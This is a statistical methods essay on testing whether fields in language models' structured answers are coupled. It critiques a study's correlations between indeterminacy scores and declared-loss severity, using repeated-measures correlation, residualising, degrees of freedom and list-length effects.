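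*Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) gives an example in which the correlations within and between participants have opposite signs. Eleven people each completed four blocks of a visual search task. Reaction time and accuracy correlated at −0.41 within participants and at 0.59 across the participants' averages. Pooling the 44 blocks gave a correlation of 0.38 (p = 0.01), which is statistically significant but has the wrong sign for describing how the two measures change together from block to block.

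The same split applies to the −0.82 correlation between truth (T) and indeterminacy (I) under the S1 prompt. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache publish the average and standard deviation of both scores for every statement, which is enough to estimate the correlation within statements if −0.82 covers all 100 answers. About 62 percent of the variance in T and 59 percent of that in I lies between statements, and the five pairs of averages correlate at −0.92. Differences between statements therefore contribute about −0.56 to the pooled correlation, and the remaining −0.26 implies a within-statement correlation of about −0.66.

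T and I move in opposite directions even when the statement stays the same, but roughly two thirds of the published correlation comes from differences between statements. The −0.66 still mixes four models, so some of it may come from differences in how the models rate the same statement, which could occur even if T and I were unrelated across the repeats of any one model.

### Mason's raw correlation

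Across the 125 answers to the declared-loss prompt, Mason found a correlation of 0.78 between I and the severity of the worst loss. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.83. Using ranks reduces the influence of a few extreme answers, but it doesn't correct for differences between statements, because a statement that gets high scores also gets high ranks.

The p-values are below $10^{-26}$ and $10^{-32}$. The standard formula gives these values for 125 independent answers, but the answers fall into 25 cells of five repeats and concern only five statements. A correlation of 0.78 would have a p-value of about 4 in a million over 25 independent pairs, and 0.12 over five. If the claim is about uncertain statements in general, the most important sample size is the number of statements, which is five.

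Mason also calculated the correlation separately for each of the five models, and it was significant in every one (p < 0.001). This removes one confounder, since some models write higher numbers than others in every field.

Computing the correlation separately for each model does not remove the effect of differences between statements. Each model's 25 answers consist of five answers to each of five statements, so a per-model correlation still pools across statements. If a model gave the same answer every time it was shown a given statement, its 25 answers would occupy only five points on a graph, with five answers at each. If those five points correlate at 0.62, so do the 25 answers, but the p-value drops from 0.26 for five observations to just under 0.001 for 25. The model would pass the per-model test even though its answers never vary within a statement and so provide no evidence that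 its fields are coupled.

Both uncoupled and informed compliance therefore predict the raw result. Agreement among the five models adds little evidence on this point, since all five read the same statements. A test of coupling has to compare answers only within each cell and then combine the results from all 25 cells. Mason does try to remove the effects of statement and model in a further step.

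### What each correlation can show

A correlation across stimuli is evidence of content sensitivity if the stimulus averages differ by more than chance. Under blind compliance, the averages differ only by chance, but they can still correlate because, with only five repeats, some stimuli will happen to get more of the answers in which the model writes high numbers in both fields. The evaluator should therefore first check that the averages differ by more than the variation among repeats would produce. If they do, and both fields rank the stimuli similarly, the model has used their content in both fields.

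A correlation between the average values of two fields does not necessarily mean that the model used one field in filling the other. Inferring this from the averages would be a version of the ecological fallacy, which is drawing a conclusion about individuals from figures about groups. Robinson illustrated the problem with the 1930 US census. Foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate than native-born people, with a correlation of 0.118 across individuals. Across the Census Bureau's nine regions, however, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was −0.619, because immigrants tended to live in regions where illiteracy was low.

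The choice of groups mattered as well. When Robinson used the 48 states instead of the nine regions, the correlation was −0.526, which researchers later corrected to −0.46. Larger groups usually give stronger correlations, because averaging removes more of the variation that doesn't fit the pattern. Similarly, if an evaluator averages the results for a hundred statements by category, such as paradoxes or moral conflicts, the correlation across categories will probably be higher than the correlation across single statements, but it won't be stronger evidence.

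The within-stimulus correlation measures only whether chance variation in one field accompanies variation in the other across repeated responses to the same stimulus. If the model complies with the format but fills in each field independently, this correlation should be zero, so a reliably positive value is evidence against uncoupled compliance.

The comparison with neurons is helpful up to a point. Two neurons may fluctuate together because both receive the same varying input from elsewhere in the brain. A language model given the same prompt twice performs the same computation, apart from small numerical differences, and its answers diverge only once the software draws different tokens. If one of five repeats has both a higher I than usual and a more severe worst loss, the two are almost certainly linked by the text the model had already written in that repeat.

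An assessment that existed before the first token of the answer would be the same in all five repeats of a cell, so it cannot explain why the repeats differ. It may influence how the model continues after drawing a given I, but so may the model's knowledge of what the field names mean. A within-stimulus correlation can therefore show that the fields are coupled, but it is weak evidence that they report an assessment the model had made before answering.

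Bland and Altman describe the standard statistical method for estimating the within-stimulus correlation. They fit one straight line per subject, all with the same slope. The correlation has the same sign as the slope, and its square is the share of the within-subject variation that the slope explains. This is exactly $r_W$. Bakdash and Marusich call it the repeated measures correlation and provide software for it. For language models, the cell takes the place of the subject.

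Subtracting the averages reduces the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating chance variation, and the p-value should account for this. With $N$ subjects and $k$ repeats each, the test has $N(k-1)-1$ degrees of freedom. Mason's 25 cells of five repeats would leave 99, compared with 123 for an ordinary correlation over 125 answers.

Bakdash and Marusich point out that a correlation near zero can have several causes: the fields may be unrelated in every subject, they may be related positively in some subjects and negatively in others, or they may vary over too narrow a range. They recommend plotting the data to find out which. If an evaluator published only the coefficient, readers could not tell whether the model's fields were unrelated or were related differently for different statements.

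### Answers that hardly vary

The narrow range is a serious problem for language models. If a field has the same value in every repeat, all its deviations from the cell average are zero, so the formula for that cell becomes zero divided by zero and the correlation is undefined rather than zero.

Mason's results for the paradox under the S1 prompt, which asks only for scores, show how common this can be. Claude, DeepSeek and Llama each gave one triple of scores in all five repeats, and Mistral gave the same triple in four of the five. Qwen alternated between T=0.5, I=1, F=0.5 and T=0, I=1, F=0, but I is 1 in both, so its answers also provide no variation in indeterminacy. If the declared-loss prompt produced similar answers, four of the five cells for the paradox could not be used to test whether I and severity vary together.

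The declared-loss prompt may well leave less variation than S1 does. Mason reports that the variance of I was 3 to 38 times smaller under it than under the three numeric prompts combined. For the stars, the variance fell from 0.1112 to 0.0029, or from about 0.33 to 0.05 in standard deviation. Part of the larger variance probably comes from combining prompts that obtain I in different ways, since S3 calculates it from a probability. The smaller variance still means that most answers lay within about 0.05 of the average, which is half the step between 0.9 and 1.

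Mason takes the fall in variance as a sign that declaring losses anchors the scores. That may be true, but it makes the correlation test less informative, because the more firmly the prompt fixes I, the less variation in I remains to correlate with severity.

A cell in which neither field varies adds nothing to any of the sums, so it doesn't affect the combined estimate. If I is constant but severity varies, the cell adds to the squared deviations of severity but not to the products, which pulls the within-stimulus correlation towards zero. For example, a model that always gave the paradox I=1 while its worst severity varied between 0.8 and 1 would reduce the combined estimate.

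Small cells can also exaggerate a correlation. Suppose four answers have I=1 and a worst severity of 1, and the fifth has 0.8 and 0.7. The cell's correlation is exactly 1, because any two distinct points lie on a straight line. This result depends entirely on the fifth answer. If its severity had been higher than the others while its I was lower, the correlation would have been −1. Even without such repeats, two unrelated, normally distributed fields would have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 in about 39 percent of five-answer cells.

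Other studies find that the variation in repeated scores depends heavily on the model. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models graded 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions three times each at temperature zero. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores was 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro, which reached 1.16 on one answer. A within-stimulus correlation over all three models would therefore describe almost only GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini.

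*LLM Judges as Raters* divides the variance of essay scores by source. Differences between essays accounted for 56.7 percent, differences in strictness between the judging models for 16.7 percent, and repeats by the same judge on the same essay (a cell) for 7.8 percent. If two fields each had 7.8 percent of their variance within cells, the equation for the split, with cells in place of stimuli, implies that the within-cell correlation could contribute at most 0.078 to the pooled correlation. Changing the within-cell correlation from −1 to 1 would therefore change the pooled correlation by less than 0.16.

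Low variation also reduces what repeats reveal about the stimuli. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured how similar ten judgments by one model of the same item were, compared with judgments of other items for which the correct answer was the same. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all repeats agree and 0 if they are no more alike than judgments of different items, ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. With an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, the value of $N$ repeats in independent judgments is

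$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Ten repeats were thus equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgments. Adding repeats cannot raise this number above $1/\rho$, which is 2 when $\rho$ is 0.5. If Mason's answers were as correlated as these judgments, the five repeats in a cell would be equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.7 independent answers about the statement.

*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) gives little evidence that the variation among a model's repeated ratings indicates how debatable a stimulus is. The researchers asked people and language models to rate tweets on social attributes and calculated the spread of ratings for each item. The models' ratings varied less than the human ones, and the items on which a model varied most were often not those on which people disagreed most. The comparison is uneven, as the researchers acknowledge,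 because the human ratings came from people with different backgrounds and the model's from one model asked repeatedly. Asking one person ten times would probably also produce less variation than asking ten people.

An evaluator can get more variation by raising the temperature or by taking more repeats. Mason suggests 30 or more repeats for the unstable cases. More repeats help only if the model sometimes changes its answer. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more frequent, so the correlation describes how the model continues after an answer it would rarely give at ordinary settings. The correlation is still informative about coupling, since the question is whether severity follows I, but the evaluator should report the temperature with it.

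### Generative agents over six days

In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) provide a much larger case in which the within and between parts differ. They test whether people simulated by language models change from day to day as real people do.

The study created 300 fictional employees, with personalities drawn from published statistics, and followed each for six working days. It set indicators of what each day was like for the employee, and one fixed model turned these into a narrative. Then 36 other models read the same narratives and, answering as the employee, rated work engagement, psychological safety (confidence that the team tolerates interpersonal risk), creativity and trust in the team. The analysis covers the 34 models that completed the task.

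Vaid and Whillans studied changes within a person by subtracting each employee's averages and correlating the day's indicators with the day's scores. In 72.6 percent of these relations, the direction agreed with published research on people. The paper also reports a higher figure, 84.3 percent, for differences between people, such as whether more conscientious employees are more engaged.

The within-person correlations were much weaker than in studies of people, at around 0.05 in absolute value compared with 0.20 to 0.70. In one check, the figure was 0.059 at a temperature of 0.8 and 0.060 at zero, so random token sampling did not explain the low correlations. When the models rated the same narrative again, the reliability of a single rating was 0.97, meaning that only about 3 percent of the variance came from differences between ratings of the same text.

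Vaid and Whillans say the correlation is at the noise floor, the size that chance alone would typically produce, which they put at 0.023 for 1,800 person-days. That fits the correlations of 0.023 to 0.028 they got from three models in the GPT-4.1 family, but a correlation of 0.06 is more than twice the floor. The agreement in direction also suggests a faint signal, since pure noise would get the sign right about half the time.

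Vaid and Whillans's main explanation is that models give "safe" answers, moving a score in the right direction but by too little. This can't fully explain a low correlation, because correlation does not depend on the size of the movements. If a model halved every daily deviation, the correlation would stay the same. Something else must cause most of the daily variation in the scores. The narratives contain many details besides any one indicator, and the indicator reaches the rating model only through the story that another model wrote about it. Vaid and Whillans mention this double translation as one of four causes, and it seems more convincing than safe answers.

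They also tried states that vary more from day to day in people. Fatigue had the highest correlation, at 0.075, followed by flow at 0.069 and exhaustion at 0.058. They report 0.023 for the original four states, about a third as large. They conclude that the correlation is limited by how much a state varies within a person. The contrast with the original states supports this, but the order among the new ones does not, because exhaustion has the largest share of day-to-day variation and the smallest correlation of the new states. Each estimate also rests on only eight relations.

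The benchmark correlates an input with a score across days. Each day has its own narrative and is therefore a new stimulus, so the correlation measures content sensitivity within one simulated person, in the terms used for Mason's study. It does not test field coupling, which is a relationship between two scores. A test of coupling would require having a model rate one day's narrative many times and checking whether engagement and trust rise together across those ratings. With a reliability of 0.97 for both scores, even perfect coupling would add only about 0.03 to their pooled correlation.

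## Removing stimulus difficulty and model effects

Residualising a field means subtracting from each value the part that a known factor predicts, as the within-stimulus correlation does with the stimulus averages. Mason residualises indeterminacy (I) and severity first by statement, then by statement and model together. A correlation of 0.29 remains, which Mason reads as a relation within cells, but the procedure doesn't isolate the cells, so the correlation could also come from differences between them.

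### The two-way model

Let $x_{smk}$ be the I score in answer $k$ of model $m$ to statement $s$. The two-way model splits it into five parts:

$$x_{smk} = \mu + \alpha_s + \beta_m + \gamma_{sm} + \varepsilon_{smk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_s$ is how far the average for statement $s$ across all models is above or below $\mu$, and $\beta_m$ is how far model $m$ tends to score above or below the other models. $\varepsilon_{smk}$ is the variation among repeats.

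The remaining term, $\gamma_{sm}$, is the interaction, the part of a cell's average that the separate statement and model effects do not account for. Under the scores-only prompt S1, DeepSeek always gave the paradox an I of 0.5, while Claude and Llama always gave it 1. If DeepSeek gave every statement an I 0.5 lower than they did, $\beta_m$ would account for the difference, but a difference only on the paradox would be an interaction.

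The procedure has three steps, and the evaluator carries out the first two for each field separately:

1. Subtract the statement's average from every answer about that statement. This removes $\alpha_s$.
2. Fit the statement and model effects together and subtract both. If every model answers every statement equally often, the residual is

$$e_{smk} = x_{smk} - \bar{x}_s - \bar{x}_m + \bar{x}$$

3. Correlate the residuals of one field with those of the other.

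The second step adds the overall average $\bar{x}$ back because both subtracted averages contain it. If some answers are missing, simple averages no longer separate the two effects, and the evaluator needs a least-squares fit instead.

This fit is additive, meaning it assumes that a statement shifts every model's score by the same amount. Apart from estimation error, the additive residual $e_{smk}$ equals $\gamma_{sm} + \varepsilon_{smk}$, so it still includes the interaction $\gamma_{sm}$.

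Interactions are often large in evaluations of language models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) fits a fuller version of the two-way model, with terms for prompt wording and temperature. In one application, three models judged whether 141 answers were safe. The interaction between judge and item accounted for 16.7 percent of the variance of the overall safety score, and general differences between judges accounted for 43.8 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the interaction between question and tested model accounted for 10.5 percent. These are shares of the uncertainty in an average score, so they don't carry over directly to single answers, but a fit without the interaction clearly omits a real effect.

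### What survives in Mason's data

Mason correlates I with two summaries of the declared losses: their average severity, and the severity of the worst one.

| Correlation with I | Raw | Statement effects removed | Statement and model effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 0.43 | 0.02 | Not reported |
| Worst severity | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The raw correlation between I and average severity was confounded by statement difficulty. After the subtraction the p-value is 0.81, and Mason accepts that harder statements had raised both quantities. In a breakdown that appears to cover Mistral alone, the losses for John's height have an average severity of 0.510, compared with 0.748 to 0.795 for the other four statements. If I was also lower for John's height, that statement alone would produce a good part of the raw correlation.

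The 0.02 still contains model effects, which can hide a relation as well as create one. Suppose models that write higher I scores also pad their lists with trivial losses, which lowers their average severity. The two quantities would then move in opposite directions across models, which could cancel a positive relation within each model. The missing entry in the table would show whether this happened.

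Removing statement effects lowers the correlation between the I score and the worst severity from 0.78 to 0.54, and removing model effects as well lowers it to 0.29. The second drop occurs because models that write higher I scores also tend to declare a more severe worst loss. The remaining correlation is modest, with either field's residuals accounting for about 8 percent of the variance in the other's (0.29² = 0.084).

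### Why the 0.29 may not come from within cells

Mason concludes that the surviving correlation is a "within-cell structural relationship" that neither the statements' difficulty nor the models' general levels can explain. The second half of that conclusion is right for averages taken under this prompt. The first half doesn't follow, as a small invented example shows. Two models assess two statements, and the cells have these averages in both fields:

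| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Statement's average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each model always gives the same answer to a given statement, so nothing varies within any cell. The statements have equal averages, and so do the models, so the additive fit removes only the overall level. The residual for model A on statement 1 is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 = −0.2, and the other three are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. The second field has the same residuals, so the two sets correlate perfectly. With five repeats per cell, an evaluator would have 20 answers and a correlation of 1 after double residualising, but no evidence about how the fields vary together within a cell.

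Mason's results suggest that the real data contain interactions. For each model, Mason adds up the absolute differences in T, I and F between the paradox and the statement about the stars. If statement and model effects were additive, every model's scores would change by the same amounts between the two statements, so the sums would be equal. The sums were 0.000 for Mistral, 0.034 for Claude, 0.040 for Llama, 0.340 for Qwen and 0.540 for DeepSeek. Variation among repeats could explain the small gaps but hardly the large ones. The sums combine all three scores, so they don't show how much of the interaction lies in I.

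Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, encountered the same pitfall and avoided it. They had 15 open-weight models answer 529 Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities nobody can look up. The models worked in teams of 2 to 30 copies, and the researchers analysed 2.51 million answers the copies gave before communicating. They tested whether teammates' errors were correlated after accounting for the problem itself. When they subtracted only each problem's average error, the teammates' residuals correlated at up to 0.65. When they subtracted the average error for each problem in each run, the correlations fell to between −0.010 and 0.032.

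The explanation was that some models' runs had used different versions of the prompt, so all members of a team shared whatever shift their version caused. An evaluator who had stopped at the first subtraction might have concluded that the copies were influencing one another, even though they had never communicated.

The correct test for Mason's claim subtracts each cell's own average from both fields:

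$$d_{smk} = x_{smk} - \bar{x}_{sm}$$

This removes $\mu$, $\alpha_s$, $\beta_m$ and $\gamma_{sm}$ together and leaves only the variation among repeats. In the invented example every $d$ is zero, so the correlation is correctly undefined. Mason has published the 125 answers, so anyone can run this test without querying a model. To get a p-value that doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions, the evaluator can shuffle the five worst severities among the five answers in each cell, recompute the correlation, and repeat several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

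Nobody can work out the result of that test from the 0.29 alone. Like the pooled correlation, the additive residual correlation is a blend of two others, one between the interactions and one among the repeats:

$$r_e = \sqrt{h_x h_y}\; r_\gamma + \sqrt{(1-h_x)(1-h_y)}\; r_d$$

Here $h_x$ and $h_y$ are the shares of each field's residual variance that lie between cells. If both are one half, an $r_\gamma$ of 0.58 with an $r_d$ of zero would give 0.29, and so would an $r_\gamma$ of zero with an $r_d$ of 0.58. The correlation among repeats could also be negative, since an $r_\gamma$ of 0.90 with an $r_d$ of −0.32 gives 0.29 too.

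### The number of independent observations

Mason reports a p-value below 0.001 for the correlation of 0.29. The ordinary formula gives about 0.001 for 125 independent answers, so the published figure seems to come from it. That formula allows 123 degrees of freedom, but the fit estimates nine quantities (one overall average, four free statement effects and four free model effects). The correlation uses one more degree of freedom, which leaves 125 − 9 − 1 = 115.

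This correction changes little, but it still assumes that the answers are independent apart from the fitted effects. If an interaction remains, the five answers in a cell share it. In the extreme case, the repeats never vary and all the remaining covariance is between cells. The evaluator then has only 25 data points, one per cell. The fit uses nine degrees of freedom and the correlation uses one, leaving 15.

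| Assumption | Degrees of freedom | p for r = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 independent answers and no fitted effects | 123 | 0.0010 |
| Statement and model effects fitted, answers otherwise independent | 115 | 0.0015 |
| Cell averages subtracted, 0.29 found among the repeats | 99 | 0.0033 |
| Repeats identical, 0.29 found between cells | 15 | 0.26 |

The last row is an illustration and probably too harsh, because some of the real repeats vary. If half of each field's residual variance came from the repeats but all of the covariance still lay between cells, the correlation between the interactions would be 0.58, with a p-value of about 0.015 on 15 degrees of freedom. So the interactions may well be related, but the evidence would be far weaker than a p-value below 0.001, and it would concern differences between cells rather than a link within them.

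The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.54, for which Mason reports a p-value below $10^{-10}$. If the repeats were identical, there would be only 25 distinct cells. After removing the five statement averages, the correlation would have 19 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.01.

How much the repeats should count depends on the claim. *From Prompts to Constructs*, a 2025 framework for using language models in psychology, explains that repeated answers in fresh contexts may be independent draws from one model's distribution for one prompt, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. If the claim is only that the two fields vary together in these 25 cells, repeats are the right unit and 99 degrees of freedom are defensible. The near-zero correlations that Fortuna and Bertalanič found after subtracting the right averages support this.

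A claim about uncertain statements in general rests on only Mason's five statements, one for each kind of uncertainty. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication to analyse individual answers as though each came from a separate participant. For studies with very few models, it recommends describing only the tested models and generalising over items drawn from a defined population. Mason's statements were not drawn from such a population. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes a related error, the fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers treat the stimuli or samples they drew as if they were the only ones possible.

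Mason has five statements and five models, too few for reliable clustered standard errors, which allow for answers in the same group being alike. These standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time gives one 8 to 12 percent of the time.

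Other recent studies are stricter about what they count as an independent observation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a question, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which in one analysis reduces 670 judged answers to 52 units. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests language models for human illusions about time, built 6,684 pairs of scenarios from 115 templates and calculates its standard errors by template. When it compares models with people, its statistical model also includes a separate term for every combination of language model and template, the interaction that additive residualising omits.

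### The worst loss and the length of the list

Only the worst severity keeps its correlation with I, and the worst of several numbers depends on how many there are. Suppose a model draws each severity at random between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws lies below $t$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $t^n$. The expected maximum is therefore

$$E[\max] = \int_0^1 (1 - t^n)\, dt = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

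For two losses this is 0.67 and for five it is 0.83. The expected average is 0.5 however many losses the model lists.

Mason reports that Claude and Mistral list four to six losses per answer, while Llama and DeepSeek list two or three. A longer list gives a model more chances to include a high number, so its worst severity will tend to be higher even if it judges each obstacle no more harshly. If the models with longer lists also give higher I scores, the two fields will correlate across models. This may partly explain why the correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.29 when Mason removed the model effects.

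Removing each model's average doesn't correct for list lengths that vary between statements or between repeats. Suppose a model gives a statement an I of 0.6 and lists two losses half the time, and gives it 0.8 and lists five the other half. It draws each severity at random, independently of I. The average severity is then unrelated to I, but the worst severity correlates with it at about 0.39. Mason found this same pattern, with no relation for the average and a moderate one for the maximum, and in this example it comes entirely from the number of losses.

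Such a model would still show a kind of coupling, since it writes a longer list when it reports more indeterminacy. But this links I to the length of the list, not to severity. Real severities also aren't uniform. Many lie between 0.8 and 1, where extra losses can raise the maximum only slightly, so the effect in Mason's data may be much smaller than in the example.

The average has the opposite weakness. If a model names one decisive obstacle of severity 0.9 and then adds two minor ones of 0.3 each, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.5, although the statement is no easier to assess. The maximum also fits the prompt's definitions better, so it is a sensible choice if the analysis accounts for the length of the list.

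With the existing data, an evaluator could add the number of losses to the fit as a predictor, or use only the severity of the first loss in each list. A new experiment could ask for exactly three losses. If the correlation between I and the worst severity persisted within cells under that prompt, list length could not be the cause.

### When the stimulus effect is the signal

Residualising can also remove too much. A perfect assessor would give each statement the correct I and severity every time. Its answers would vary only between statements, so subtracting each statement's average would leave nothing to correlate. A careless model that ignored the statement, picked a random number each time and wrote it in both fields would have perfectly correlated residuals, so it would look better than the perfect assessor on the residualised correlation alone.

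Subtracting the stimulus effect is therefore right for testing field coupling, but wrong for testing whether the fields contain a sound assessment of the stimulus. Mason calls the relation between average severity and I a "stimulus-level confound". It is one in a test of coupling, but a model that recognises which statements are hard to settle should give those statements a higher I and higher severities. The 0.02 is therefore not evidence against that kind of assessment.

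Model effects can be signal too. A model with more knowledge of astronomy than another may justifiably report fewer obstacles to assessing statements about stars. The interaction between model and statement may be the most informative part. If DeepSeek rates the paradox as less indeterminate than the other models do, and also rates its worst obstacle there as less severe, the two fields are consistent in a way specific to that model and statement. Neither a general habit of writing low numbers nor the statement's average difficulty would explain this. A correlation of 0.29 that came from interactions would therefore still be interesting, although a model that simply makes its severities fit its I would also produce it.

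*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) gives an honest account of such an adjustment. It compares a model's reasoning in English and another language to test whether low similarity between the two is a sign that both answers are wrong. Hard questions produce more shared errors, so the study adjusts for difficulty, which it measures by counting correct answers. But the similarity score is also supposed to detect correctness, so the adjustment removes part of the effect under test. The study therefore treats the adjusted result as a lower bound. It also does not rely on the unadjusted result, which may reflect only the difficulty of the questions.

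Removing a baseline can strengthen a correlation. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses the geometry of a model's internal features to try to predict which topics the model will get wrong in a given language. Within each language, the geometric measure correlated negatively with accuracy, often moderately or strongly. When the researchers pooled all languages, the correlation was only weakly negative, because differences in how hard the languages are for the model obscured the pattern. They used the within-language figure as their main result because they wanted to know which topics would fail in a particular language. Evaluators of structured outputs should likewise choose between pooled and within-group correlations based on the question they want to answer.

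### Item difficulty and agreement between models

Research on whether language models agree too much with each other has had to make the same choice. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that judging "too much" requires a null model, a description of how often independent models would agree anyway. The simplest one uses only accuracy. If two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly, it predicts that both will be correct on 64 percent. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60 percent of the other half right. Each model's accuracy is still 80 percent, but both are correct on 68 percent because the questions vary in difficulty.

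Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters with two large sets of results, 72 models on 14,042 questions from HELM and 451 models on 11,994 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They recorded each answer as right or wrong and compared four null models. Two came from earlier studies and adjusted only for accuracy. The other two came from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together. In its full form, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

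$$p_{ij} = \Phi(a_i \theta_j + b_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is how easy the question is, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The restricted form gives every question the same difficulty.

They then subtracted the predicted probability from each result and correlated the residuals of every pair of evaluated models. This is residualising again, applied to models instead of fields. Under the three null models without item difficulty, the residuals showed a clear positive correlation. Adding item difficulty removed much of it, and on HELM the evaluated models looked roughly independent.

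Jo and colleagues are cautious about that last result because the method has no outside measure of each question's difficulty and infers it from the models' own answers. If all the models fail a question because they learned the same mistake, the method rates the question as hard. The problem is worst when the models are in fact alike. A later analysis supported this concern for HELM, where the models differed in little more than overall accuracy, which left too little variety to reveal any other form of dependence. On the Leaderboard, the models fell into two clusters that matched who had built them rather than what they were good at, and the researchers conclude that some excess agreement there is real.

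Subtracting each item's average score can reverse the correlation between models when there are few of them. If only two models score the same items, one model's residual is always the opposite of the other's, so the residuals have a correlation of −1 however closely the original scores agreed. For $m$ equally variable models, the average correlation between residuals is −1/(m − 1), or −0.25 for five models. This distortion doesn't affect Mason's test because the test correlates two fields rather than two models.

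Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null model can account for any pattern of agreement while treating the models as independent. One such null gives each model its own success probability on each question, set to 1 if the model got the question right and 0 if it got it wrong. In practice, they gave each model several abilities instead of one, and the residual correlations shrank towards zero in both data sets as they raised the number of abilities to 64.

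So an evaluator cannot determine from the data alone how much to subtract. Jo and colleagues recommend deciding on theoretical grounds which variation the null may explain away, and then checking whether the result holds under every reasonable null. Mason follows the second half of this advice for the worst severity by reporting the raw correlation and both residualised ones. But Mason does not report the correlation after subtracting cell averages, which the within-cell claim requires.

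### How well one prompt measures difficulty

The statement average that Mason subtracts comes from a single prompt. Subtracting it removes the statement's effect under that prompt, whatever the cause, but the average cannot be taken as a stable measure of the statement's difficulty.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) examined how far item difficulty depends on the prompt. They tested 15 open models (135 million to 7 billion parameters) on 2,365 questions from the science test ARC-Easy. Each model answered every question under 32 configurations, which combined four instruction wordings, four orders of the answer options, and the presence or absence of two solved examples. For each model, they calculated how reliably a single configuration measures which questions are hard. Reliability here is the share of the variation between questions that comes from lasting differences rather than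 from the configuration.

That reliability was at most 0.65 for every model, and as low as 0.04 for two small models that answered almost at random. It never exceeded 0.62 on three further benchmarks, tested with 11 of the models. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 on ARC-Easy for every model that did better than chance. These figures concern right and wrong answers from fairly small models, so they may not apply to I scores from Claude or DeepSeek.

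Low reliability matters most when an evaluator takes the measure of difficulty from somewhere else, such as another prompt, and uses it to adjust the correlation between two fields. Suppose both fields correlate at 0.8 with a statement's true difficulty and have no other link. Their raw correlation is 0.64. Adjusting for the true difficulty would reduce it to zero, but adjusting for a measure with a reliability of 0.65 leaves

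$$\frac{0.64 - 0.64 \times 0.65}{1 - 0.64 \times 0.65} \approx 0.38$$

The evaluator would find a sizable correlation "after controlling for difficulty" between two fields that share nothing except difficulty. With a reliability of 0.98, which the 32-configuration average reached for several models, the remaining correlation would be about 0.03.

Noise can also make a real correlation look weaker than it is. The textbook correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This is dangerous after residualising, because most of the lasting differences are gone and the reliabilities may be close to zero. Li and Ni tried the correction on two scores for how difficult images are to learn, within each of the 100 classes of a standard image collection. In 70 classes it produced an impossible correlation, above 1 or below −1. They propose correcting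 only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero. An evaluator who wanted to argue that Mason's 0.29 understates the true relation would first have to show that both reliabilities meet this condition.

When Li and Ni took both image scores from the same training run, the scores' errors correlated at 0.28, because whatever was peculiar to the run affected both. They avoided this by taking each score from a different run. The same problem applies to structured outputs, and an evaluator could use the same design on Mason's data by pairing the I from one repeat with the worst severity from a different repeat in the same cell, after removing the statement and model effects. A correlation should remain if the 0.29 comes from interactions, but it should drop to about zero if the 0.29 comes from the two fields varying together within single answers. Any remaining correlation would still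 have an ordinary explanation, because in every repeat the model generated its severities after that repeat's own I, and I varies little within a cell.

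## Asking for each field separately

If someone ran the missing test on Mason's data and found that I and the worst severity rise and fall together among the repeats in a cell, that would refute uncoupled compliance but wouldn't explain the link. The declared-loss prompt puts I before the losses, so the model may choose a severity to match the number it has just written. Or its reading of the statement may have raised both fields, and would have raised the severity even if the form had no slot for I. Matching the number requires no judgement about the obstacles, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the model assessed them has to distinguish between these two explanations.

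### What copying and a common cause predict

A simple model shows what each explanation predicts. Let $z$ be the model's assessment of the statement before it writes anything, and $v$ the severity of the worst loss:

$$I = z + e, \qquad v = a z + b I + f$$

The terms $e$ and $f$ are random variation from sampling tokens. The coefficient $a$ is the strength of the common cause, and $b$ is the strength of copying.

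All repeats in a cell start from the same prompt, so $z$ is constant within the cell. The covariance of I and $v$ there is therefore $b\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$, which doesn't depend on $a$. Between statements $z$ varies, and the average severity rises by $a+b$ per unit of $z$. If the evaluator asks for the severity in a conversation where no I has appeared, that slope falls to $a$.

In this model, a within-cell correlation measures only copying, while Mason's conclusion about a pre-existing assessment concerns $a$. The correlation between statements is more relevant to that conclusion, provided the evaluator has ruled out copying.

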